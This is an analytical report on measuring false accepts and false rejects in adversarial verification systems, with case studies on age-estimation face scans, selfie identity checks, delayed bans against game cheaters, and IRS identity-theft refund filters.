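Facial hair is good evidence of age in ordinary photographs because children don't have it. A model trained on such photographs is likely to rely on it, and it may be easier to learn than subtler signs, such as the proportions of the face. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The training data do little to correct the reliance on such cues, because they contain few children with beards or lipstick. Stubble is also easy to fake, like the texts in the Kenyan experiment.

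To correct this, Sarridis and colleagues added altered pictures of children, labelled as underage, to the training data. They left each model's image processing unchanged and trained a small new classifier on its output. When the altered pictures equalled 1% of the underage examples, ordinary training still left the MiVOLO version with a false accept rate of 40.8% for the most effective disguise. A method called BPA, which sorts the training pictures into groups and gives more weight to those that contradict the usual pattern, cut that rate to 7.0%. With BPA, the worst false accept rates for the seven models ranged from 4.4% to 10.8%.

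Without BPA, more examples helped too. When altered pictures equalled 10% of the underage examples, ordinary training brought MiVOLO's worst rate down to 18.6%.

An operator could do the same with any trick it hears about by drawing the disguise on old photographs of children whose ages it knows. It doesn't have to catch children using the trick first. A benefits agency can't create labelled examples of fraud so easily.

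But the conditions were favourable, as they were in the early spam experiments. The test used the same four drawings as the training data, so it didn't measure how the retrained classifiers would handle a new disguise. It also measured errors only on children's faces, so it wouldn't show whether a classifier that had learned to give less weight to stubble was refusing young men with real beards.

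### From a model's errors to a site's

Sarridis and colleagues got the 61% figure by drawing on photographs rather than real faces and testing the models alone, so it doesn't show what share of children could get past a real site. A site may also have a challenge age, a liveness check or information about the user's account, each of which can stop a child whose age the model has overestimated.

The tests also leave out the hardest cases. In one collection, all the underage faces belonged to children aged 3 to 9. The children with the most reason to try to pass as older are probably 11 or 12, and they need a much smaller change in estimated age to succeed.

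### Children who never reach a scan

A child can also get in without a face scan if the site classifies her as an adult by other means. Four of the nine social media services in Ofcom's report ask for a date of birth and then use behavioural age prediction, in which a model predicts from a user's activity and account details whether she is a child. They ask for a face scan or other proof only in certain cases, such as when the prediction is uncertain or the user tries to open restricted content. The behavioural model is therefore the main classifier on these services, and some children it wrongly classifies as adults are never asked for a scan or other proof.

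Ofcom tested these models indirectly, by comparing the number of users each service treated as children with its own estimate of how many children used the service. Some services' numbers were consistently lower than Ofcom's, so those services may have missed many children. The comparison is rough because Ofcom's estimates included people who browse without logging in, while most of the services counted only accounts.

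Australia seems to have a similar gap. According to Nansen and colleagues, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed parents and found that around seven in ten children with accounts on several major platforms still had access. Biometric Update cites early eSafety evidence that most children who still held accounts had never had to take an age check. Better face scans would do nothing about those accounts. But if platforms start to scan everyone, many more children will have a reason to learn the tricks, and false accepts could rise.

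Behavioural prediction is more useful as a second check. It can detect that a child is using her brother's verified account, which a single scan can't. It is probably also hard to game, because she would have to act like an adult for as long as she used the account, which would defeat much of the purpose of having one. However, it needs data on her behaviour, which takes time to collect. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rules it out as a way to enforce a minimum age, because a child must already have joined before the model can work.

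### What regulators found and asked platforms to change

Many services lacked basic protections. Five of the social media services in Ofcom's main report used face scans to restrict particular content to adults, and four of those five had no challenge age. Two of the four dating services had no liveness check. Many services checked each user only once, so anyone who got past that scan could stay.

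Ofcom told services to add challenge ages and liveness checks, and to consider repeating the age check, for example after a new login or suspicious behaviour. AVPA also recommends repeat checks, retry limits and continuous monitoring of behaviour. Retry limits seem especially important for face scans, because a child can change her appearance or the lighting between attempts.

Dating services provide the best evidence that operators may detect few of the children who get in. User reports and automated detection later identified fewer than 0.04% of users who completed an age check on these services between July and November 2025 as under 18. But Ofcom also used data from a panel whose members let a research company track their devices. In December 2025, 12% of the panel's 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the rules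 took effect. Visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, so some had probably got into the apps.

The panel included only 193 people of that age in May and 118 in December, so the true share could have risen or fallen by about seven percentage points. The data also count visits, not successful age checks. The dating services have since begun to add challenge ages and liveness checks, but the figures are too early to show whether these measures helped.

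This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the same systems twice, but none of them tested one face scanner at two dates to see whether it accepted more children as they learned to game it. The laboratory tests show that some disguises can raise false accepts, and the focus groups show that children share them, but the size of any increase on a real site is unknown.

Britain's planned ban on social media for under-16s may provide better evidence. Ofcom published *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) in October to help Parliament prepare for the ban. The regulator accepts face scans, photo ID, digital identity services and bank-based checks to establish that someone is 16, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods*. Ofcom also expects platforms to look for children who get through, by making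 underage accounts easy to report and by using behavioural prediction.

TechRadar's *Ofcom reveals age-check methods for UK social media ban* cites research by the mobile operator EE in which 42% of 11- to 15-year-olds planned to get round the ban. The government expects the ban to start in spring 2027, and Society for Computers & Law reports that Ofcom will publish research on circumvention within a year of that. To show whether false accepts are rising, the researchers would need to test the same services at least twice, with children of known ages who are free to use any tricks known at the time.

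## Selfie checks in online identity verification

A phone compares a face with a template its owner enrolled, but a bank that opens accounts online has no such template for a new applicant, so it takes one from her passport or driving licence. She photographs the document and then herself, and software checks whether both pictures are genuine and show the same person. Government agencies use similar checks for benefits. Persona, a company that runs these checks for other businesses, has published an account of how fraudsters respond.

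### Which steps a fraudster has to beat

In a remote check, the applicant photographs her identity document, and software looks for signs of forgery. She then takes a selfie or a short video. A face match compares it with the photograph on the document, and a liveness check tests whether it shows a live person or a copy of a face. Active liveness checks ask her to blink or turn her head, for example, while passive ones only analyse the pictures.

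An honest applicant has to pass every step, but a fraudster may only have to fool one. NIST sets a different limit on false accepts for each:

| Type of fraud | Step that has to fail | NIST's limit on false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Forged document with the fraudster's own photograph | Document check | 10% |
| Stolen document, fraudster's own face | Face match | 0.01% |
| Stolen document, copy of the owner's face | Liveness check | Under 7% |

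The limit for forged documents is the loosest. A fraudster who puts his own photograph on a forged document passes the face match and the liveness check without faking his selfie, so only the document check or a search of official records can stop him.

An honest applicant can be wrongly rejected at any step, so the errors accumulate. NIST allows document checks to reject up to 10% of genuine documents and face matches to reject up to 1% of genuine users. If these errors were independent, a service at both limits would reject 10.9% of honest applicants, not counting those rejected by the liveness check.

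### In front of the camera and behind it

A fraudster with a stolen document can submit a copy of the owner's face in two ways. In a presentation attack, he shows the copy to the camera. In an injection attack, he bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or generated video into the data stream (*Virtual camera detection*, 2025). Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, identifies three places where the fake can enter: the camera feed, the app or device, and the connection between the app and the remote service (Biometric Update, *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes*, 2026).

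Generated faces and injection are separate problems that often occur together. A fraudster can hold a screen showing a generated face up to a real camera, or inject genuine footage of someone who didn't know she was being filmed. Software that analyses the picture may catch a generated face whether it was shown to the camera or injected, while software that checks where the picture came from can catch an injection even if the picture is flawless. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes one such source check using the phone's motion sensors. A phone in someone's hand moves during a selfie, while an injected video may arrive with no motion data or with data that doesn't fit.

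Laboratories test systems against presentation attacks under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and against injection attacks under CEN/TS 18099, a European specification from late 2024. Haider warns buyers in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* that a system that passes one test may fail the other. In July 2025, NIST began requiring services to look for signs that a picture didn't come from a real camera, and to analyse every picture for manipulation.

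Fraudsters may have moved to injection partly because presentation attacks had become harder, an explanation the analyst Alan Goode gives in Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*. It is plausible, and the standard model predicts such a switch. But Goode's firm sells market reports on injection detection, and the article gives no counts of the two kinds of attack over time.

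### A model withdrawn because it worked

*Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling* (Yeh, Lee and Pan, published by Persona in October 2025) gives the example of a new model for stopping fraud with stolen identity documents. The model did very well on test data. Within hours of launch, fraudsters noticed that their method had stopped working and stopped using it. The model then had little fraud left to catch, so its measured performance fell sharply, and the operator withdrew it. The fraudsters came back, and fraud surged.

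The operator's mistake was to rely on measures such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of refused cases that are fraud. Recall is the share of fraud that the model refuses, or 100% minus the false accept rate. Yeh and colleagues give no figures, but the following invented ones, for one day's use of a single fraud method, show how the mistake could happen.

| | Fraudsters who try | Refused | Let in | Honest people refused | Precision | Recall |
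|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before launch | 200 | 190 | 10 | 100 | 66% | 95% |
| Day after launch | 15 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 5% | 33% |
| After withdrawal | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | – | – |

Precision falls because the model still rejects 100 honest people a day but hardly any fraudsters. Recall falls because most of the fraudsters who keep trying are ones the model misses. If those who kept trying had been a random sample of the original 200, recall would have stayed near 95%.

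The false accept rate rises from 5% to 67%, but the model still lets in only 10 fraudsters a day. An operator who looks only at the rates will withdraw the model. Each day, that spares 100 honest people but lets in 190 more fraudsters.

The example assumes that the fraudsters give up. If the 185 who stopped had switched to another method that nobody was checking for, the total number of false accepts would hardly have changed. The operator can't tell whether fraudsters gave up or switched just by counting attempts with the old method.

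### Setting the false reject rate first

Yeh and colleagues' solution is to measure performance on a curated set of known attacks, sorted into types, instead of on incoming fraud. For selfies, the main types are generated images, altered photographs, computer-rendered characters, replayed recordings, physical copies such as masks, and disguises. They divide these further, for example by the kind of software that generated an image, and add new types as they find them. One attack can belong to several types. Each model targets a few types, and its capture rate is the share of attacks of those types that it refuses.

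They use live cases to measure false rejects, on the reasoning that honest users don't adapt to the model. The procedure, which they call sorted rejection labelling, works as follows:

1. The operator decides what share of all cases may be false rejects, such as 0.1%, which allows 1,000 in a million.
2. The model scores the million cases and ranks them from most to least suspicious.
3. Reviewers start with the most suspicious case and work down, marking each as honest or fraudulent, until they have found 1,000 honest people.
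4. The score of the last of those people becomes the threshold.
5. The operator applies this threshold to the curated attacks and calculates the capture rate.

Suppose the reviewers find 1,500 frauds by the time they reach the thousandth honest person. They have then labelled only 2,500 cases out of a million. If 65% of the curated attacks score above the threshold, the capture rate is 65%, and the model is good enough to launch under the criteria that Yeh and colleagues typically use:

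| Permitted false rejects | Honest people refused per million cases | Minimum capture rate | Recommended response to a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 40% | Refuse automatically |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 60% | Refuse automatically if the business is sensitive to risk |
| 1% | 10,000 | 80% | Ask for a second check or send to a human reviewer |

Catching more fraud requires more false rejects per fraud caught at each successive level. If one case in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that just meets the criterion at the first, second or third level catches 400, 600 or 800 of the 1,000 frauds in a million cases. Moving from the first level to the second adds 4.5 false rejects for each additional fraud caught, and moving from the second to the third adds 45. That explains why Yeh and colleagues recommend a second check at the 1% level instead of an automatic refusal.

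Their false reject rate divides false rejects by all cases, whereas the usual definition divides by honest cases only. This avoids having to count the honest cases and makes almost no difference when fraud is rare, but it matters during a large attack. If fraudsters add a million cases to an existing million, a 0.1% rate allows 2,000 false rejects instead of 1,000. The operator could refuse honest people twice as often without changing the reported rate.

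### How false rejects add up across models

A service that runs many specialised models refuses an honest person if any model does, so false rejects add up across models much as false accepts do across retries. Ten models that each refuse 0.1% of honest people, with independent errors, would together refuse almost 1%. The total would be only 0.1% if all ten refused the same people, but Yeh and colleagues say that their models' errors don't overlap perfectly. They find it impractical to test each new model together with all the existing ones, so they let the total rise for a while, then reset the combined system's thresholds to bring it back to the target.

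Resetting the thresholds means catching somewhat fewer attacks. The operator would have to limit each of ten independent models to about 0.01% to bring the total back to 0.1%. At that level, Yeh and colleagues require a model to catch only 40% of its attacks instead of 60%. A capture rate measured at launch can therefore be out of date even if no fraudster has adapted.

### What the curated attacks can't measure

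Persona sells the checks that the paper describes, and the paper gives little evidence for its claims. Yeh and colleagues report large savings in labelling and much more consistent measurements, but publish no figures for either. They also don't publish false accepts over time before and after a launch, so the withdrawn model is a convincing example without measurements to support it.

The capture rate is stable partly because the curated attacks can't respond to the model. A fraudster who invents a new trick doesn't lower the capture rate until someone notices the trick and adds it to the set. The average can also mislead when every trick is known. If a model stops eight of ten equally common attack types and misses the other two, its measured capture rate is 80%, but it catches nothing once all the fraudsters have switched to those two. Yeh and colleagues observe that fraudsters look for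 the weakest point and exploit it on a large scale. They track the capture rate of each attack type separately, which would expose a weakness against a known attack but not an unknown one.

Labelling only the riskiest cases also misses frauds that score below the threshold. In the example with a million cases, nobody reviews the 997,500 below it. If there were 5,000 frauds in total, the model would have missed 3,500 of them, a false accept rate of 70%, while the estimate from the curated set was 35%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated fraudsters aim for medium scores, which nobody reviews, and they are exploring ways to combine weak signals from several models. A random audit of accepted cases would reveal such frauds.

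Their method has one clear advantage over a laboratory test because it measures false rejects on real users. That matters because the rate can change with the conditions of use. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on 634 volunteers with three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to refuse 1% of genuine users. On average, the systems refused 4% in office light when staff guided the volunteers, 8% when volunteers took their own selfies with an automatic app, and 14% in low light.

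A few bad systems raised these averages, but only one of the nine refused fewer than 3% of users in all three settings on every phone. Another refused nobody in office light but 66% of iPhone users in low light. Nobody in this experiment was trying to cheat, so natural variation alone can make a laboratory false reject rate badly wrong.

Bad light also makes fraud harder to see, and some fraudsters exploit this. Persona's policy is to refuse unclear pictures and let the user try again. Honest users usually send a better picture the second time, and Persona uses a separate model to detect people who keep sending bad ones. If reviewers don't count these first refusals as false rejects, the reported false reject rate will understate how often honest people have to repeat the check.

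### What independent tests found

NIST also fixes the false reject rate before measuring false accepts. It uses 1% in its tests of liveness software and 0.3% in *FATE MORPH*, a continuing test of software that detects blended photographs of two people. In these tests, however, outsiders choose the attacks and publish the results.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the most informative recent tests in 2025. Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* report the results for each step:

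| Step | Systems | A strong result | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 7 | Accepted 0.88% of forgeries and refused 3.15% of genuine documents | Accepted 5.68% to 76.68% of forgeries in their worst conditions |
| Face match | 16 | Five met the high-performance goal on every measure | Nine let in too many impostors who resembled the owner demographically |
| Passive liveness | 12 | Accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused under 0.5% of genuine users | The other 11 all missed the limit for attacks |
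| Active liveness | 6 | Accepted 3.3% of attacks and refused 4.8% of genuine users | Three missed the limit for attacks |

Several passive liveness systems accepted 80% or more of attacks under the worst combination of phone and attack type, and one accepted all of them. A fraudster can choose both the phone and the attack. If he can find the worst combination by trial and error, the worst-case rate is a better guide than the average to what will happen after launch.

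In the face-match results, the median system's false accept rate was about 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. A thief who can choose from many stolen documents will presumably pick one whose owner resembles him.

An earlier DHS test set a benchmark of under 3% of attacks accepted, with vendors aiming for 1% false rejects, according to Biometric Update. At 1% false rejects, Persona's criterion would let a model launch even if it missed a fifth of its attacks. Persona applies this criterion to single models that work alongside others, while DHS tested each vendor's liveness system as a whole, so the gap does not show that Persona's standards are far lower. The right figure to compare would be the capture rate of Persona's combined system, which Persona does not publish.

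The evidence on generated faces is weaker. DHS planned to start accepting systems in December 2026 for its first dedicated test on generated faces. It hadn't published the protocol when it announced the test, so it was unclear whether the test would include injection. According to NIST's *GenAI*, a project that builds harder tests for deepfake detectors, performance drops by 45% to 50% between academic tests and real use. That figure covers detectors in general, not just those used in identity checks.

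Private laboratories report much better results for injection attacks. According to Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, one product stopped every attack in an evaluation of 900 attempts and refused two of 300 genuine users. The attacks included face swaps and other generated faces. If 600 of the attempts were attacks, the actual false accept rate for that mix of attacks could be as high as about 0.5%. Another product also stopped every attack and refused 1.3% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection*.

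Products can evidently detect known injections without rejecting many honest people. But fewer than a dozen vendors had announced independent results under the European specification when the first of these tests took place, and a vendor that fails has little reason to announce it. The results also come from a single evaluation, and none of these public tests measures whether more fraud gets through a given system in use as fraudsters learn.

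### Limiting what a refused user learns

A fraudster who can adjust one feature precisely needs, in principle, only ten yes-or-no answers to locate a threshold to within a thousandth of its range. Operators therefore try to limit the number of answers and make each one less useful.

A cap on retries is the simplest measure, but it does little if the fraudster can start again as someone else. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) describes a case in which Spanish police accuse a suspect of using live face swaps to pose as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates. The attempts averaged fewer than 1.3 per identity, so a cap on attempts per identity would probably have stopped few of them. A brief lag in the video exposed the suspect.

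The operator has to link such attempts to count them together. NIST recommends that services recognise returning devices and watch for unusually frequent attempts. Argos Identity, a rival of Persona, limits how many people can pass on one device and searches for duplicate faces. Persona's *Selfie liveness detection* advertises a tool that traces similar selfies to the same attacker. A search for duplicate faces would miss a fraudster who generates a different face each time, but he might still use the same phone or sit in the same room.

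Linking applications that share a device or a face also causes false rejects, for example when a family shares a phone or twins apply separately. NIST allows a search for duplicate faces to produce up to one false match per 1,000 searches, which could affect 100 people in 100,000 honest applications. It therefore requires a human to review a match before the service refuses anyone because of it.

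Refusals that give no reason are harder on honest users. Someone who isn't told that her selfie was too dark will send another dark one. An operator can explain problems with picture quality and stay silent about suspected fraud, though a fraudster who gets no explanation may infer that his picture was clear enough and something else gave him away. NIST requires services to give refused applicants a way to contest the result, and recommends offering them help from a trained person. Honest applicants can then get a mistake corrected without the operator having to tell everyone why they were refused.

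### Delayed bans in online games

The operator can also wait before it acts, so that the fraudster doesn't know which attempt gave him away. Identity companies say little about whether they do this, but Riot Games has explained in detail why it waits. Its Vanguard software looks for cheating programs on players' computers, and a false accept here is a cheater whom Riot allows to keep playing.

*Vanguard x VALORANT* (Chavez, 2024) explains that Riot often detects a cheater immediately but delays the ban. If bans were instant, the maker of a cheating program could change one thing at a time, test each change on a new account, and soon learn what Vanguard, Riot's anti-cheat software, was detecting. Delaying bans slows this process and keeps the detection useful for longer.

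Twenty one-hour tests take less than a day, but if each ban comes a week later, they take 20 weeks when run one after another. A tester with 20 accounts could still run them all in the same week. Delays therefore work best when accounts are expensive or the operator can link them. Riot also suspends repeat offenders whose hardware it recognises, which makes new test accounts more expensive.

Delays in banning cheaters hurt other players. Riot said in 2024 that it took 10 to 15 matches to ban a cheater, according to SiegeGG. Valorant teams have five players, so a cheater could face 50 opponents in ten matches, and those who lost would drop in the rankings. Riot began refunding lost ranking points in March 2025, Sportskeeda reports, but only for matches from the previous week and up to a cap (Hotspawn's *Ranked Rollbacks drop with VALORANT Patch 10.05*).

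Riot limits how long it delays bans. Phillip Koskinas, its head of anti-cheat, reported in */dev* (writing as mirageofpenguins) that cheaters in League of Legends used to play more than 45 games before a ban. After Vanguard arrived in 2024, they played fewer than 10, and most of the remaining delay was deliberate. He describes a balance, because faster bans lead cheat makers to update their cheats faster, which makes new cheats harder to detect.

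Neither post compares detections with and without a delay, so the only evidence they give for the benefit is Riot's judgement. There is some evidence that cheaters take advantage when no new detections are released. Riot stopped releasing them over the holidays at the end of 2024, and Koskinas blamed this for a rise in cheating, according to WIN.gg's *Vanguard hits new record of Valorant cheating player bans*. From 10 to 13 January, Vanguard banned or suspended about seven players a minute, more than four times its average over the game's first four years. But people also have more time to play during the holidays, and some of the bans came from Riot catching up after the pause.

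For a bank, delay means opening an account for someone it already believes is a fraudster. Suppose each detected fraudster costs the bank $20 before it closes the account, and each undetected one costs $1,000. Waiting saves money if it prevents more than one undetected fraud for every 50 detected. The bank can reduce the $20 by keeping limits low on new accounts and requiring another check before the first large withdrawal, which Haider recommends for other reasons. A service that gives access to medical records can't limit its losses this way, because the harm can occur as soon as it lets the fraudster in.

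## Stolen-identity tax refunds in the United States: counting what the filters missed

A bank can set low limits on a suspicious new account, but a tax refund usually goes out in one payment. A thief who has someone's name and Social Security number can file a tax return in that person's name, report wages and the tax withheld from them, and claim a refund. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to decide whether the return came from the person it names. A false accept is a refund the IRS pays to a thief, and a false reject is an honest return it holds back.

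Operators of verification classifiers rarely publish estimates of their false accepts. The IRS has published such estimates for several years, and government auditors have examined its methods.

### Paying before the records arrive

The IRS receives income reports from employers and pension funds, but not always in time to catch invented wages before it pays refunds. GAO's *Identity Theft* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a "look-back" model in which the IRS pays refunds after selected checks and completes the others later.

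Employers must now send wage statements by January 31, around the start of the filing season, but pension funds and casinos have until March 31. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reports in *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026) that in the 2024 season the IRS lacked the matching form for 15 million of the 20 million returns that reported pension income. Those 15 million returns claimed over $46 billion in refunds.

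The IRS uses filters to choose which returns to hold. Its Return Review Program gives each return several scores for signs of fraud, based partly on earlier years' returns (GAO, *Tax Fraud and Noncompliance*, 2018). A second system applies fixed rules, using criteria such as income, withholding, age, filing history and whether the filer is in prison (Accounting Today, *IRS detecting and stopping more ID theft on tax returns*).

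When a filter flags a return, the IRS first checks its own records for evidence that the filer is genuine. If it finds none, it sends a letter asking the filer to prove their identity online, by phone, in person or by mail. It releases the refund if the filer passes and the return has no other problems. If nobody replies, it presumes that the filer is a thief and keeps the money.

### Refunds stopped and refunds paid

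The table shows the IRS's estimates in billions of dollars. The 2013 figures come from GAO, the 2014 figures from GAO's *Identity Theft and Tax Fraud* (2016), the 2016 figures from Tax Notes' *TIGTA Reviews IRS Efforts to Combat Tax-Related Identity Theft*, and the 2017 and 2018 figures from TIGTA's *Constantly Evolving Refund Fraud Patterns Require Continued Refinement* (2020). Attempted fraud is the sum of refunds stopped and refunds paid. A dash means these reports give no comparable figure.

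| Year | Attempted | Stopped | Paid to thieves | Share of attempted money paid | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 30.0 | 24.2 | 5.8 | 19% | First estimate of refunds paid was 5.2 |
| 2014 | 25.6 | 22.5 | 3.1 | 12% | New method, which leaves out some small refunds |
| 2015 | – | – | – | – | Refunds paid now include small ones |
| 2016 | 12.2–12.9 | 10.6 | 1.7–2.3 | 14–18% | Better data on rejected electronic returns |
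| 2017 | 11.9–12.4 | 11.8 | 0.11–0.60 | 0.9–4.8% | Refunds stopped now count each return once |
| 2018 | 6.1–6.5 | 6.0–6.1 | 0.09–0.38 | 1.5–5.9% | Same analysis as 2017 |

Estimated payments to thieves fell by more than 90% in five years. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the estimation method changed, but at least one change, the inclusion of small refunds, should have raised the later estimates and made the fall look smaller.

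The share of money that got through is less reliable because, until 2017, the IRS counted a fraudulent return again each time another defence caught it, which inflated the total for refunds stopped. If repeats made up a third of that total in 2014, thieves got 17% of the money they tried to steal that year rather than 12%.

Only 2017 and 2018 are directly comparable. Payments to thieves seem to have fallen between those years, but attempted fraud fell by about half, and the ranges for the share of attempted fraud that was paid overlap almost completely. The filters may have been no better in 2018, and payments may have fallen only because thieves tried less often or for less money.

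The IRS has not published a comparable estimate of refunds paid in the newest reports from TIGTA, which give only what the filters stopped.

### How thieves adapted

Better data on their victims helped thieves get past the filters and then the identity check. The check used to rely on questions that only the real taxpayer should have been able to answer, but a thief with enough of her personal data could answer them too. The IRS estimated that about 7,200 fraudulent returns passed the check in the 2015 season and cost $30 million, and GAO thought the true cost was probably higher. The IRS took the online version down in 2016 and relaunched it in October 2018 with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

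GAO warned that thieves were also obtaining more personal and financial information and using it to file returns that looked legitimate (Tax Notes). By 2020, IRS managers were calling these "high consistency" returns because their contents closely matched what the real taxpayer would have filed.

Other thieves exploited a threshold below which the filters ignored refunds because so little money was at stake. In December 2018, TIGTA reported 27,566 suspicious returns below the threshold, which claimed less than $50 each on average, and urged the IRS to reconsider, but the IRS declined. During the 2019 season, thieves filed returns with small refunds to steal tax that their victims had paid in advance. The IRS stopped 1,559 of these returns but missed 1,323 others, with refunds totaling $14 million, or over $10,000 each. It updated the filters on May 31, after the main filing season. A bunching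 test might have revealed the scheme earlier if the claims had clustered just below the threshold.

Closing a gap like this can delay refunds for honest filers. In 2024, the IRS extended some filters to a type of return they had previously excluded. (TIGTA's report blacks out which type.) Flagged returns of this type rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. The filters therefore caught about 71,000 more returns that the IRS hadn't found to be legitimate, but also held about 114,000 more legitimate ones.

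### Which defences made the difference

The largest proportional drop in payments to thieves came in 2017, from about $2 billion to at most $0.6 billion. That was the first season in which employers had to send wage statements by January 31. The deadline may have contributed to the drop, because the IRS could check more wages before it paid refunds.

Earlier wage reporting is a plausible cause of the drop, but other factors could have contributed. The online identity check was still down. In January 2017, the IRS started asking a debit-card company about suspicious refunds and exchanging fraud alerts with states and tax firms. In February, it introduced a new telephone check. None of the auditors' reports separates the effect of earlier wage reporting from the effects of these other factors.

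The IRS estimates that an earlier deadline for the forms that still arrive late, including those for pensions and gambling winnings, could protect another $944 million over ten years. That is about $94 million a year, much less than the drop in 2017.

The evidence for data sharing is more direct, though results varied by programme. In 2019, the IRS sent debit-card companies 428,679 inquiries and used the answers to confirm 131,431 fraudulent refunds worth over $483 million. Banks that spotted questionable refunds helped protect another $294 million, up from $112 million a year earlier. The alert exchange cost $6.0 million to run that season and helped the IRS stop only about $1.9 million in fraudulent refunds, although managers argued that it also had benefits they couldn't measure, such as deterrence.

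Even the debit-card figure doesn't show how much fraud would otherwise have got through. The IRS asked the companies only about returns it already suspected, and the identity check might have stopped many of those anyway.

### Honest filers caught by the filters

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, tracks the share of flagged returns that turn out to be legitimate, which it calls the false-detection rate. This rate is much higher than the false reject rate. In 2024, the filters flagged 2.4 million legitimate returns, which was about half of all flagged returns but only about 1.5% of all returns filed.

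| Year | Returns flagged | Confirmed as identity theft | Refunds stopped by the filters | Legitimate share of flagged returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 season | 3.8 million | – | – | 34% |
| 2017 | – | 652,000 | $7.2 billion | – |
| 2018 | – | 649,000 | $3.1 billion | – |
| 2019 | – | 443,000 | $1.9 billion | – |
| 2021 | 4.1 million | – | – | Over 61% |
| 2023 | – | – | – | 55% |
| 2024 | 4.4 million | 185,000 | $4.2 billion | 52% |
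| 2025, to November | 3.0 million | 144,000 | $2.8 billion | – |
| 2026, to February 26 | – | 19,000 | $0.14 billion | – |

The 2015 figures are the Taxpayer Advocate's, as reported in Intuit's *IRS Falling Down on the Job of Helping ID Theft Victims*, and the latest are from TIGTA (2026). The refund figures in this table don't continue the earlier series. In 2018, the filters stopped $3.1 billion in refunds, while the broader estimate of $6.0 billion also included refunds stopped by other defences, such as locks on dead people's tax accounts.

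The IRS aimed for a false-detection rate of 49% in 2017, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Fraud Detection*, but the rate averaged 59% from 2018 to 2022. The number of honest returns held also seems to have risen, from about 1.3 million in the 2015 season to about 2.5 million in 2021. The higher rate alone would not show that honest people were worse off, because the rate can also rise when thieves give up, as with the withdrawn model for stolen identity documents.

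### When silence counts as fraud

The IRS doesn't always find out whether a return it holds back is fraudulent. By the end of 2024, it had confirmed 185,000 of that year's flagged returns as identity theft and 2.4 million as legitimate, leaving about 1.8 million undecided. Many of those filers had presumably not answered the letter.

Some people who don't answer the IRS's identity-verification letters are honest. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024) reports that the IRS archived 49,510 returns for that tax year because the filers didn't reply, and that these returns later proved legitimate. The filers took an average of 18 months to prove who they were. Many people in a related study said they never received the letter.

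In an experiment, the office identified about 88,000 silent filers who were probably honest and offered help to a sample of nearly 4,000. Just over 7% of that sample then proved their identity, compared with 3.1% of those who got no offer.

A 2019 IRS pilot got a much better response. The IRS sent a second letter to 12,750 filers who had not answered the first but seemed honest based on another Treasury bureau's records, and 5,960 of them proved their identity. The IRS confirmed another 4,275 returns as identity theft, with refunds totaling $197 million. One return accounted for over $187 million of that, so dollar totals can be a poor guide to how many thieves the IRS has stopped.

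The people in both groups already looked honest, so the results don't apply to everyone who stays silent. But a model trained on data that counts silence as proof of fraud would refuse some honest people.

### Fraud that leaves no trace

The IRS knows much less about the returns it accepts. It finds fraud among them mainly when a second return arrives for the same person, when a wage statement doesn't match, or when a criminal investigation uncovers it. GAO pointed out that the IRS couldn't estimate fraud that left none of these signs (Government Executive's *IRS Still Struggles With Identify Theft* (2014)).

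A thief with good records can avoid a duplicate return by using the identity of someone who doesn't need to file, and avoid a wage mismatch by copying that person's real wages. The same skill that gets his return past the filters also keeps it out of the IRS's estimate, so part of the fall in estimated payments could reflect fraud that became harder to count. The reports don't show how large that part is.

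Estimates can range widely when evidence is scarce. TIGTA reports that the IRS estimated it had paid identity thieves between about $6 million and $3.2 billion on business tax returns.

Labels also arrive late. Victims often discover the theft when the IRS rejects their own electronic return because someone has already used their Social Security number, so one false accept leads to a false reject. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Identity Theft* (2024), the IRS took an average of 676 days to resolve victims' cases in fiscal 2024. At that pace, a victim who reported a theft in April 2024 would wait until February 2026, after two more filing seasons had begun. The duplicate return gives an early warning, but the filters may have to screen returns in both seasons without a confirmed label for that case.

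### What a random audit buys

Inspectors sometimes search accepted returns for known warning signs. TIGTA found over $186 million in refunds on 2020 filings with these signs, according to Law360's *IRS Paid $186M In Refunds Despite ID Theft Flags, TIGTA Says*. This kind of search can find only fraud that resembles earlier fraud. Labelling cases in order of risk has a similar weakness.

A random audit avoids this. The operator picks accepted cases by chance and establishes the truth about each one. If a share $p$ of accepted cases is fraudulent, the chance of finding no fraud in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

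$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a sample of 3,000 accepted cases contains no fraud, probably no more than about 0.1% of all accepted cases are fraudulent. To calculate the false accept rate, the operator also needs to know how much fraud it refused.

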